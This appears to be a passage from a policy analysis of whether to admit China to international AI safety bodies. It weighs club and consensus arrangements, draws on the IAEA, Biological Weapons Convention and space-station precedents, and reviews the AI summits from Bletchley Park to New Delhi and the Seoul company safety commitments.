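| Arrangement | Willing states' standard | Rivals' standard | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body with one standard | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Club, rivals outside with no standard | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
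| Club after competition has worn its standard down | 3.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Consensus body whose rival members ignore the standard | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Separate standards for each group | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |

Most real dangers probably depend partly on the average and partly on the weakest developer. If a share q of the harm depends on the weakest, the club scores 3.6 × (1 − q), while the consensus body scores 2 whatever q is. Inclusion therefore scores higher when q is above about 44%.

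The result depends on what the rivals would do outside the body, where they may still regulate their developers for their own reasons. If they would keep to a standard of 2 anyway, leaving them out does no harm, and the club scores 4.4 on the average and 2 on the lowest. An assessment of membership should count only the difference between what a rival does inside the body and what it would have done outside.

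### Which risks depend on the weakest developer

The average is a reasonable guide for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as wrong medical advice, biased hiring software or leaks of personal data. A club that makes its own developers more careful protects the people who use their products, whatever happens elsewhere. (Computing power is only a rough stand-in for use.)

Deliberate misuse is closer to the case where safety depends on the weakest developer. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw it. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) similarly lists autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as risks from which no country is immune. The risk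 of misuse is the best reason to accept a low common standard, provided the standard covers the dangerous capability.

A careless developer matters here only if its model is good enough to do serious damage. Chinese models are some months behind the frontier, so members of a strict club could still use those months to fix vulnerable software before a model without safeguards could exploit it, but they couldn't prevent that model from appearing.

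Some dangers come instead from whoever is furthest ahead, such as losing control of a system more capable than any before it. Fudenberg and Koh's September model of pacing treats risk this way. While the leading developer belongs to the club, the club scores 6 and the consensus body 2, a larger advantage for the club than on the average. If a rival outside the club took the lead, the club would score 0 and the consensus body 2. The club could therefore stop being the better choice within a few years.

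### Letting members hold different standards

The last row of the table has the best result on both measures, and Gilligan explains why. In the model with eleven states, all members have to adopt the same limit, so admitting a reluctant state loosens the limit for everyone. Under the same assumption, states 1 and 2 could pollute more than they originally wanted to and still comply. Many treaties instead set different limits for different countries, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did.

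In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate pollution limit for each state it invites. Each invited state must prefer signing to waiting for another proposal, and prefer complying to cheating and being punished. Even a small cut by a new member benefits the others, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts in return. Adding a state therefore never makes the other invited states less cooperative.

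He gives an example with five states. Without a treaty, four would each pollute at a level of 1 and the fifth at 2. If all five join, the proposer pollutes at 0.51, three others at 0.11 each and the fifth at 1.34, a total of 2.18. If the fifth state is left out, the proposer pollutes at 0.47, the three others at 0.33 each and the fifth still at 2, a total of 3.47. Together, the four other states cut less when the least willing state is left out.

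However, the fifth state is better off outside, where it benefits from the others' cuts without making any. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that the whole proposal fails if any invited state refuses. That assumption doesn't hold for AI safety, since the Network's members would keep testing models whether or not China joined. His result weakens the argument for keeping a reluctant rival out, but it doesn't show that the rival would join.

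Some subjects need a common standard. Two institutes must use the same definitions and procedures to compare test results, though they can require different precautions. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the supposed dilemma between depth and participation is too simple because the depth of an agreement has several dimensions, including how specific it is. An AI body could specify in detail how to report a test and let each government decide what result is acceptable. Adan and colleagues recommend something close to this for the Network, which they think should not address the acceptable level of risk.

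The voting rule also matters. CSIS described the Network in 2024 as working by consensus or by opting in. If members opt in, a rival can decline a project without stopping the others, and the consensus row of the table no longer applies. CSIS also suggested giving members influence in proportion to their contributions. That would prevent a newcomer from blocking everything, though a rival with large resources could eventually gain a lot of influence.

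### When an excluded state builds its own body

An excluded state doesn't have to accept the rules others write. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe how dissatisfied coalitions combine threats to leave, pressure from within and the creation of alternatives. One method is regime shifting, or taking an issue to a different body. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, the countries with the most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO because the WTO offered better enforcement. The other method is competitive regime creation, which Guey and colleagues apply to WAICO.

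A seat may give a state less reason to build an alternative body, but the state can still build one, and it can now also threaten to walk out. A state may also build an alternative for reasons other than exclusion. Guey and colleagues present WAICO as an extension of China's long-standing ambition to make rules for AI rather than follow them. If they are right, giving China a seat in the Network might not have prevented WAICO.

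It is also unclear how much harm a second body does. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared a single central institution for AI with many separate ones and found that fragmentation has costs but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. The illustration above supports a similar conclusion. If the rivals' organization holds them to a standard of 2 while the club stays at 6, the average is 4.4, the same as in one body with separate standards. If members with a third of the club's computing power then leave for the weaker standard, the average falls to 3.6, still above the consensus body's 2.0. The larger danger is that the club lowers its standard to stop members from leaving.

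### The tiered proposal for the Network

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, proposed a compromise in 2024, shortly before the Network's first meeting. They would divide its participants into three tiers:

- Core members are countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body. They vote, lead working groups and see everything that the Network shares, and should have strong cybersecurity for that reason.
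- Associate members are mainly countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning. They join working groups and see selected material, but only observe decisions.
- Observers can be other governments, international organizations, universities, companies or individual experts. They contribute to particular projects and have no formal part in decisions.

A Chinese national institute might qualify for the core if only the first criterion applied. But Adan and colleagues suggest associate status for China, because existing members may be reluctant to work closely with it for geopolitical reasons. Associate status would let the two work together on shared interests without committing core members to work with China on subjects such as human rights.

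They also suggest admitting Chinese experts or institutions as observers in place of the government. Their candidates include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology. China had no official national institute when they made the proposal, but CnAISDA was founded three months later and would now be an obvious candidate. The members would have to decide whether to treat it as a national institute or as another observer.

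Time-limited projects, such as writing one evaluation, are the least risky part of the proposal. If cooperation with a Chinese institution goes badly, it ends with the project, whereas a standing seat is much harder to withdraw. The members also learn something from each project before they decide on the next one.

Adan and colleagues would give companies observer seats at most and keep them out of any group that sets the Network's priorities. They might also require companies to meet existing voluntary safety commitments before joining. They advise against companies sharing sensitive information or unreleased models with the whole Network, even if its membership doesn't grow. Such material could reach rival states or members with weaker cybersecurity, and companies share it now partly because the American and British governments can put pressure on them. A Chinese observer would therefore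 miss less by being excluded, since some members wouldn't see this material either.

### Objections to observer seats

An observer can learn from a meeting without promising anything in return. A researcher from Tsinghua, for example, can explain Chinese safety work and learn more about how other countries test models, but can't commit the Chinese government to testing anything. If the signalling argument is right, taking a seat that requires so little also reveals little about China's intentions. Members could ask observers for something in exchange, such as a test method or a set of results, before each new project.

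A government and its institutions can also be hard to separate. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Members worried about leaks would have to assume that the ministry could read whatever the academy received.

The opposite complaint is that observer status gives a major power too little. China may see a seat below Kenya's as an insult, and an insulting offer could do more damage than no offer. Adan and colleagues warn more generally that a formal status can disappoint those who receive it, and that the Network could become unwieldy with too many observers.

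These objections don't rule out observer seats for narrow technical work, where members want expertise and the documents aren't sensitive. They are stronger objections to using an observer seat in place of an agreement with the rival's government.

### How each form fails, and the early signs

Full membership fails when the rival can stop the others from acting. Open vetoes may be rare, because members tend to drop a proposal once they know it will fail. The signs of blocking are drafts that come back at meeting after meeting without a decision, subjects that disappear from the agenda, and members who start doing the important work in a smaller group. Members can also avoid a deadlock by agreeing on something empty. A declaration that assigns no task, sets no date and requires no developer to change anything is a warning sign, especially if it repeats the previous one. The worst outcome,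 a low standard that the rival then ignores, scores only 1.2 in the illustration.

If a rival state joins as an observer, the meetings may become a formality. Core members may move every sensitive topic to a closed session, or the rival may send people with no knowledge of the subject and no influence at home. Either can happen even when attendance is high. In a technical working group, trouble starts when delegates argue over political terms in a document about measurement or ask for material the project doesn't need.

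Companies admitted without their government may make promises that the government later overrules. An early sign of this is a company that describes its safety practices freely but always has to refer questions about future conduct to officials. Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which is the risk of capture that Adan and colleagues raise. An early sign of capture is that a working group's priorities begin to match what its largest companies already do.

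Later admission fails if the applicant stops believing that it will get in. Members can cause this by adding conditions when the applicant is close to meeting the old ones, or by waiving them for an ally. Later admission also fails if the conditions are so easy that the rival can join without changing its behavior. Publishing the conditions and a date for reviewing them would make both mistakes easier to spot.

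Exclusion fails most visibly when a rival organization forms. The number of states that sign the rival's founding agreement is a poor measure of the damage, because some will join both bodies, as Kenya has. The damage is greater if states stop taking part in the original body or adopt the rival's standards where the two conflict. Members of the original body may also cite the excluded state as a reason to weaken their own precautions, even if no rival organization forms.

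## Checking the choice against earlier technology bodies

The arguments so far rest mostly on game models, treaty theory and invented numbers. Governments faced similar choices during and after the Cold War, and enough time has passed to see what followed. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from the start and also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors. China never joined the International Space Station and built its own station.

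The same questions apply to each case: who got in, what members could see of each other's work, what happened to the competition, and what besides membership could explain the result. Three cases are too few to show how often inclusion works, but the order of events can rule out some claims about it.

### The Soviet Union inside the IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Its chief purpose was to reverse the nuclear arms race, as David Fischer, who worked there from 1957 to 1981, recalls in *Looking back* (1987). The United States and the Soviet Union would hand over fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, until neither had enough for a knock-out blow. By the time the agency began work in 1957, this plan was clearly going to fail. The United States had pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and the Soviet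 Union 50 kg, according to the agency's official history, also by Fischer.

Moscow joined the International Atomic Energy Agency to compete as well as to cooperate. The historian David Holloway explains in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Moscow wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and didn't want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. The founding talks went fairly well, and Elisabeth Roehrlich describes the understanding between the superpowers as "at times strikingly good" in *The Cold War, the developing world*. But the early meetings of the agency's Board of Governors went badly. The Board met six or seven times in 1958, for a week each time, and argued over who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. A visiting UN official remarked that the Cold War raged more fiercely there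 than at the UN itself.

Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency did not at first lead the Soviet Union to support safeguards, the agency's checks that a country isn't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1958 the Soviet Union backed an Indian proposal to delay setting up a safeguards division, but the agency's Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The Soviet Union also opposed the first safeguards system, which the Board approved in January 1961. In June 1963, however, the Soviet Union voted to extend safeguards to reactors of every size. Its ambassador, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

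Progress was quick after that. The Board had provisionally approved a much clearer system by February 1965, with no votes against. Safeguards agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states by mid-1964, and 78 reactors and four other plants in 32 states by mid-1970.

States with nuclear weapons were exempt from inspection, so American and Soviet officials cooperated on inspecting other states, and neither superpower gained a view into the other's weapons work. In 1970 and 1971 a committee wrote the inspection rules for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Japan, whose plants would be inspected, wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to check only how each state ran its own controls. The United States and the Soviet Union successfully insisted that inspectors make their own measurements.

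Meanwhile, according to Fischer, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the American peak at 31,255 in 1967. By TIME magazine's count, the Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 warheads that year and peaked at 40,159 in 1986, though some estimates of the peak are nearer 45,000. The Soviet arsenal therefore at least quadrupled over two decades while Moscow was helping the agency inspect other countries. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the two rivals built 97% of the more than 125,000 warheads ever made.

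The Soviet Union had been a member of the agency for six years when it changed its mind about safeguards, so membership alone can't explain the change. Fischer considers several other causes, including the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the hostility of China, which had turned against the Soviet Union after receiving its help with the bomb. But he has no doubt that the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The superpowers settled much of that concern outside the agency. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organization CNA, they worked out a bilateral agreement between 1964 and 1966 that denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

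Cooperation weakened again after the Cold War, although both countries were still members. Sokov (2018), in *US-Soviet Cooperation on IAEA Safeguards*, attributes the earlier success to confidential talks, personal trust between negotiators, and Moscow's ability to keep the spread of nuclear weapons separate from its other disputes. Those conditions were gone by about 2012, when Russia began to object that political motives might influence the agency's newer approach to safeguards. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, published by War on the Rocks, also describes cooperation that was once largely immune to political crises but no longer is.

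Cooperation thus rose in 1963 and fell decades later, though membership did not change. Membership did give the superpowers a working organization to use once their interests overlapped. The Board approved its new system in less than two years because it already had staff, draft rules and regular meetings. Fischer, a former official of the agency, also suggests that the bonds formed over non-proliferation may have helped restore relations near the end of the Cold War. This claim is hard to test, and he is judging his own agency's field.

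Formal membership wasn't always necessary. Sokov notes that the Soviet Union stayed out of the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, but announced that it would follow the committee's rules.

### The Soviet Union inside the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

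At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready for wartime production and could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Part of the work took place under Biopreparat, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe in their history of the programme as only ostensibly civilian. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, no nation has ever run a larger biological weapons programme.

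The other members could see only what the Soviet Union chose to show them. The breakthrough came when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits. Talks on how to do this ended without success in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

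The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification, so joining was as easy for a cheating state as for an honest one, and membership was no signal of good intentions. The Soviet Union gained respectability while giving up almost nothing. The United States and Britain gained a rule they could invoke in 1990, once they had evidence of Soviet violations from other sources. The convention didn't disarm the United States, which had decided to end its biological weapons program more than two years before signing, but it probably made a later American return to such weapons harder.

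Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret US programme continued after November 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have led the Soviet Union to make much more anthrax. In his testimony, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the false story did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The two views are compatible if Soviet leaders cheated for their own reasons and then made more anthrax because of the story. In any case, the convention gave the United States no way to prove that it had stopped.

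American and European programmes later paid to convert the sites of Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture to civilian work. This gave outsiders access that the convention had not, and they were satisfied that the sites had changed.

### China outside the International Space Station

Opponents of excluding China from technology projects often argue that Congress shut it out of the International Space Station in 2011 and that China responded by building its own station. The law, known as the Wolf Amendment, barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorized it. Congress has kept renewing the ban, and later versions exempt activities that NASA certifies as posing no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

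| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1992 | China's leadership approves a crewed space programme in three steps, the last of them a space station |
| January 1998 | The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states sign the International Space Station agreement |
| October 2003 | China sends its first astronaut into orbit |
| October 2007 | A Chinese vice-minister says that China hopes to join the international station |
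| September 2010 | China's leadership approves the space station project itself |
| April 2011 | The Wolf Amendment becomes law |
| September 2011 | China launches Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory |
| April 2021 | China launches the core module of its station |
| Late 2022 | China completes the station's basic structure of three modules |

The Wolf Amendment can't have prompted China's decision to build a space station, because China's leaders made that decision more than 18 years before the law passed and approved the project about seven months before it. Tiangong-1 launched five months after the law passed, far too soon to be a response.

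It is harder to dismiss the broader claim that a seat might have led Beijing to postpone its own station or build a smaller one. The International Space Station's partners had kept China out long before 2011, and a Chinese official was still asking to join in 2007. But China's 1992 plan for a station came more than five years before the international agreement, and at a time when China had no crewed spacecraft to bring to a partnership. China was also carrying out that plan when it asked for a seat in 2007, which suggests that it wanted the seat in addition to its own station.

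In 2010 China aimed to finish its space station around 2020, but it finished two years late, partly because the heavy rocket it needed failed in 2017. The delay is only weak evidence that exclusion did not speed up the work, because the rocket failure could hide some acceleration. Exclusion probably removed one reason to slow down, but it did not cause the programme.

Exclusion also failed to keep spacecraft technology from China. Russia sold China some of this technology in the 1990s and trained Chinese astronauts, while it was a partner in the International Space Station. Once China had its own station to offer, it could compete for partners. In 2019, China and the UN's space office chose nine experiments for the station, involving institutions in 17 countries.

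Officials also applied the Wolf Amendment more widely than its text required. In 2013 the organizers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese researchers. Wolf himself objected that the law restricted bilateral dealings, not conferences of this kind, and NASA reversed the decision. An exclusion can widen in practice because officials take less personal risk by refusing a Chinese visitor than by admitting one.

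### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors have something to count. Experts working for the IAEA in the late 1960s developed the material balance area, a defined part of a plant for which inspectors compare what came in, what went out and what is left:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of material, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If it has only 89 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Ten inspectors tested this kind of accounting at a reprocessing plant in New York State in 1967, and less than 0.3% of the material that passed through remained unaccounted for.

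The sum wouldn't work for an AI model, because someone who copies its weights leaves the original in place, and the books still balance after the theft. Inspectors could count advanced chips instead, but the number of chips only limits how much computing a developer can do. Inspectors couldn't tell from the count what the developer trained, and better methods get more capability out of the same hardware.

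The IAEA also began with no way to inspect anything, which supporters of the analogy can fairly cite as a reason for patience. It opened in 1957, approved its first safeguards system in 1961 and had rules for a country's whole nuclear industry only in 1971. But its experts were learning to measure a substance that everyone already agreed was the one that mattered, while AI testers still disagree about which measurements predict danger.

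The superpowers' bargain is also harder to copy. They agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and exempted themselves from inspections. An AI body built the same way would exempt the American and Chinese developers whose models are the main concern. It could still be useful against dangers from outside both countries, such as criminals who use a model to attack hospitals or power grids. The IAEA's record suggests starting with those dangers, without expecting agreement on them to slow the rivals' own development. Before 1963, the Soviet Union was hostile to the agency's safeguards. The 1958 US agreement with Western Europe's nuclear community had left it without any oversight of West Germany, the country it distrusted most, so it had little reason to help build them. A Chinese delegation that gains nothing from a testing body's main work could behave the same way.

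Another difference is that companies own the most capable American models, whereas governments ran or tightly controlled the weapons and space programmes. A diplomat can't promise access to a model that the government doesn't own and has no legal power to inspect. Under nuclear safeguards, every state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA independently verifies the findings. An AI body could copy this by asking each government to collect test records from its developers and then checking some of them itself. Governments would first need laws that oblige the companies to cooperate.

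The Biological Weapons Convention is still a relevant comparison, even though Biopreparat hid its work and many Chinese AI developers publish their models' weights. Publishing weights reveals only the models that developers choose to release. Other members would have to trust a promise to hold back an unreleased model, or to keep a civilian laboratory out of military work, as they had to trust the Soviet promise. They could accept such a promise as a statement of a shared rule, but it would be a mistake to relax their own precautions because of it.

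The space station is a weaker guide to how quickly events would move, because a station takes decades to build and states can found an AI organization within months. The risks also differ, since a careless AI developer can harm people everywhere, while a second station endangers nobody. The test of dates still applies. If a government had drafted plans and set aside money for its own body before anyone excluded it, a seat on another body would probably not have prevented it from going ahead. Anyone who blames WAICO on China's absence from the Network would have to show that Beijing started planning WAICO after it was excluded, or expanded its plans because of the exclusion.

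## Inviting a rival's government and companies to a summit

Inviting a rival state to an AI summit carries little risk, because the summit's declaration contains no secrets and is not binding. Britain's invitation to China for the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, still drew protests from the prime minister's party and from allied governments. Later hosts in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi made different choices about whom to invite and what the summit texts should say, and the results give some evidence of what an invitation can achieve.

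### The dispute over Britain's invitation

Britain first suggested it would invite only "like-minded" governments. It then moved towards including China despite objections from the European Union, the United States and Japan, according to Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained the invitation a week before the summit, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, compared AI with nuclear power and warned that its dangers would cross borders unless everyone took part from the start. Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that China was ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI and could share its experience.

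Garfinkel and Heim wrote in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the summit might be a "fleeting opportunity" to bring China into AI governance. Participants in a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, expected China to engage more readily with rules it had helped to write.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", she wrote in a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes more of the letter, in which she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. She compared the decision with the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

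Air Street Press made the fullest case against the invitation. It argued that China's AI rules serve political control more than safety, and that its government hides accidents, as it did for four months during the SARS outbreak of 2002. It also accused China of still breaking promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The democracies, it argued, had not yet agreed among themselves whether to govern catastrophic risks, common standards or access to AI, so a rival with clear aims could steer the discussion. It wanted them to settle their own position before inviting one.

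Truss and Sunak were partly arguing about different questions. Truss predicted that China would break its promises, which matters only if the hosts of a summit ask for promises that a government could break. Sunak needed only to show that talking to China was better than not talking to it.

The United States and China kept competing as the first summit approached. The United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2023, and China, which had accepted the invitation, seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). A day after the new controls, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal that opposed technological barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Because China launched the initiative before the summit began, its delegation's treatment there can't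 have been the reason for it.

### What happened at Bletchley Park

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes the large Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety.

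China and the United States both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify the risks they shared and to build their own policies in response, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration doesn't require any developer to submit a model for testing or any government to pass a law.

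The second day was more selective. In one session, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not list China, Alibaba or Tencent.

Accounts of where Wu was that day differ. China's science ministry announced afterwards that he had attended a ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed China among the participants, Wu did not appear in the group photograph, and British officials declined to explain, according to The Japan Times (2023). According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended the summit on both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety risks. The accounts are consistent if Wu attended one closed meeting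 and Britain kept him out of the testing session.

Britain therefore included China in the declaration, as Sunak had argued it should, but left it out of the testing agreement, which was close to what his critics wanted. In his closing remarks, Sunak described the testing agreement as one between "like-minded governments" (Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had expected no agreement with it were both wrong.

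The signed declaration proved the second group wrong, but it didn't settle Truss's objection, because it contained so few obligations that China had almost nothing to break. There was also little sign at Bletchley that China would push the text in an authoritarian direction, since its government signed a document that refers several times to human rights. But Chinese regulation already used much of the language of responsible AI, and critics doubted that China's practice matched it.

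At the summit, the Chinese delegation officially called for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Building AI capacity in those countries later became WAICO's first priority. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by MR Online, some delegates had also endorsed a much stronger safety statement by a group that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The group wanted an international regulator and compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems. It also wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. Experts from a rival state can want stricter rules than either side's government, which is a good reason to invite them, though their support doesn't commit Beijing.

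### Who signed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had a leaders' session online and a ministers' session in person the next day. The organizers invited China only to the ministers' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

The ten countries and the European Union that took part in the testing session at Bletchley also backed the leaders' text, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Most of them later formed the Network. Nine of the Network's ten members in July 2026, all except Kenya, had taken part in the Bletchley session. The guest list for that one closed session therefore came close to determining the membership of a lasting body.

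China attended the ministers' session but did not sign its statement. It was the only one of the twenty governments on the list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that did not sign. The signatories promised to develop proposals for thresholds at which AI would pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their examples include a model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight.

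According to Britain's account, China took part in the safety discussions, but the account doesn't explain why China did not sign the resulting text. China may have been put off because the text was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, or because it came a day after a leaders' declaration that China had no part in writing. If the content was the problem, a host might not have won China's signature by admitting it to the talks earlier.

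At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States did not. China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative, a more senior delegate than it had sent to Bletchley. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union behind the statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. Britain, which had fought to include China fifteen months earlier, also declined to sign (RTHK, 2025). China Daily, a state newspaper, cited analysts who thought the American absence from the statement made Xi's governance initiative more relevant. Chinese institutions, including those that had just formed CnAISDA, presented their work at a side event.

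Both governments endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organizations supported it, though Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The text contained only voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities, and no concrete commitments. China was "all but absent" from the summit, according to TIME, so a signature is poor evidence that a rival took part in the discussion.

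| Summit or session | Was China there? | US signature | Chinese signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes, but not in the testing session | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | No invitation | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |

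The United States and China signed the same text only at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text required developers to change anything. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding, so a weak text doesn't guarantee agreement. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 is a more likely cause of that refusal than China's presence, since the United States signed alongside China both before and after Paris.

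### Military AI

The last row of the table is from a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in February 2023. More than 90 countries attended the Seoul meeting in September 2024, and about 60 of them, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint" for the military use of AI, according to Fox News.

Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggests that China had strategic reasons for not signing the summit's declaration. India and Israel also attended without signing, so a country didn't have to be America's main rival to refuse. The organizers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the declaration in its headline. The article describes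 a non-binding text which held that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, but neither signed the third, in Spain in February 2026. Regular invitations have evidently not been enough to keep the leading military powers committed. A state may accept that humans should control weapons but still avoid signing a document that others could use to criticize a system it plans to build.

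### What companies promised in Seoul

A company can sign a safety commitment even when its government won't. On the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the text of which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
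- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below that level;
- publish a safety framework that covers all this before the Paris summit;
- report publicly on how it carries out these promises, and share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as its home government.

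The promise not to develop or deploy a model that crosses certain thresholds goes further than anything governments signed at Bletchley. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed them. The commitments also define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. A Chinese signatory could therefore share the sensitive details with the Chinese government and give the British or American government only what it published.

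Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen. According to MLex (2025), two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to twenty.

A host can't assume that the largest developers will make commitments if it invites them to a summit. Tencent and Alibaba both attended the Bletchley summit, but neither had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025. Tencent is also on the British list of participants in Seoul. Zhipu signed the commitments even though it is not on that list.

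### What the signatories published

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework, none of them Chinese, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists all three Chinese signatories as having no framework, as well as Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

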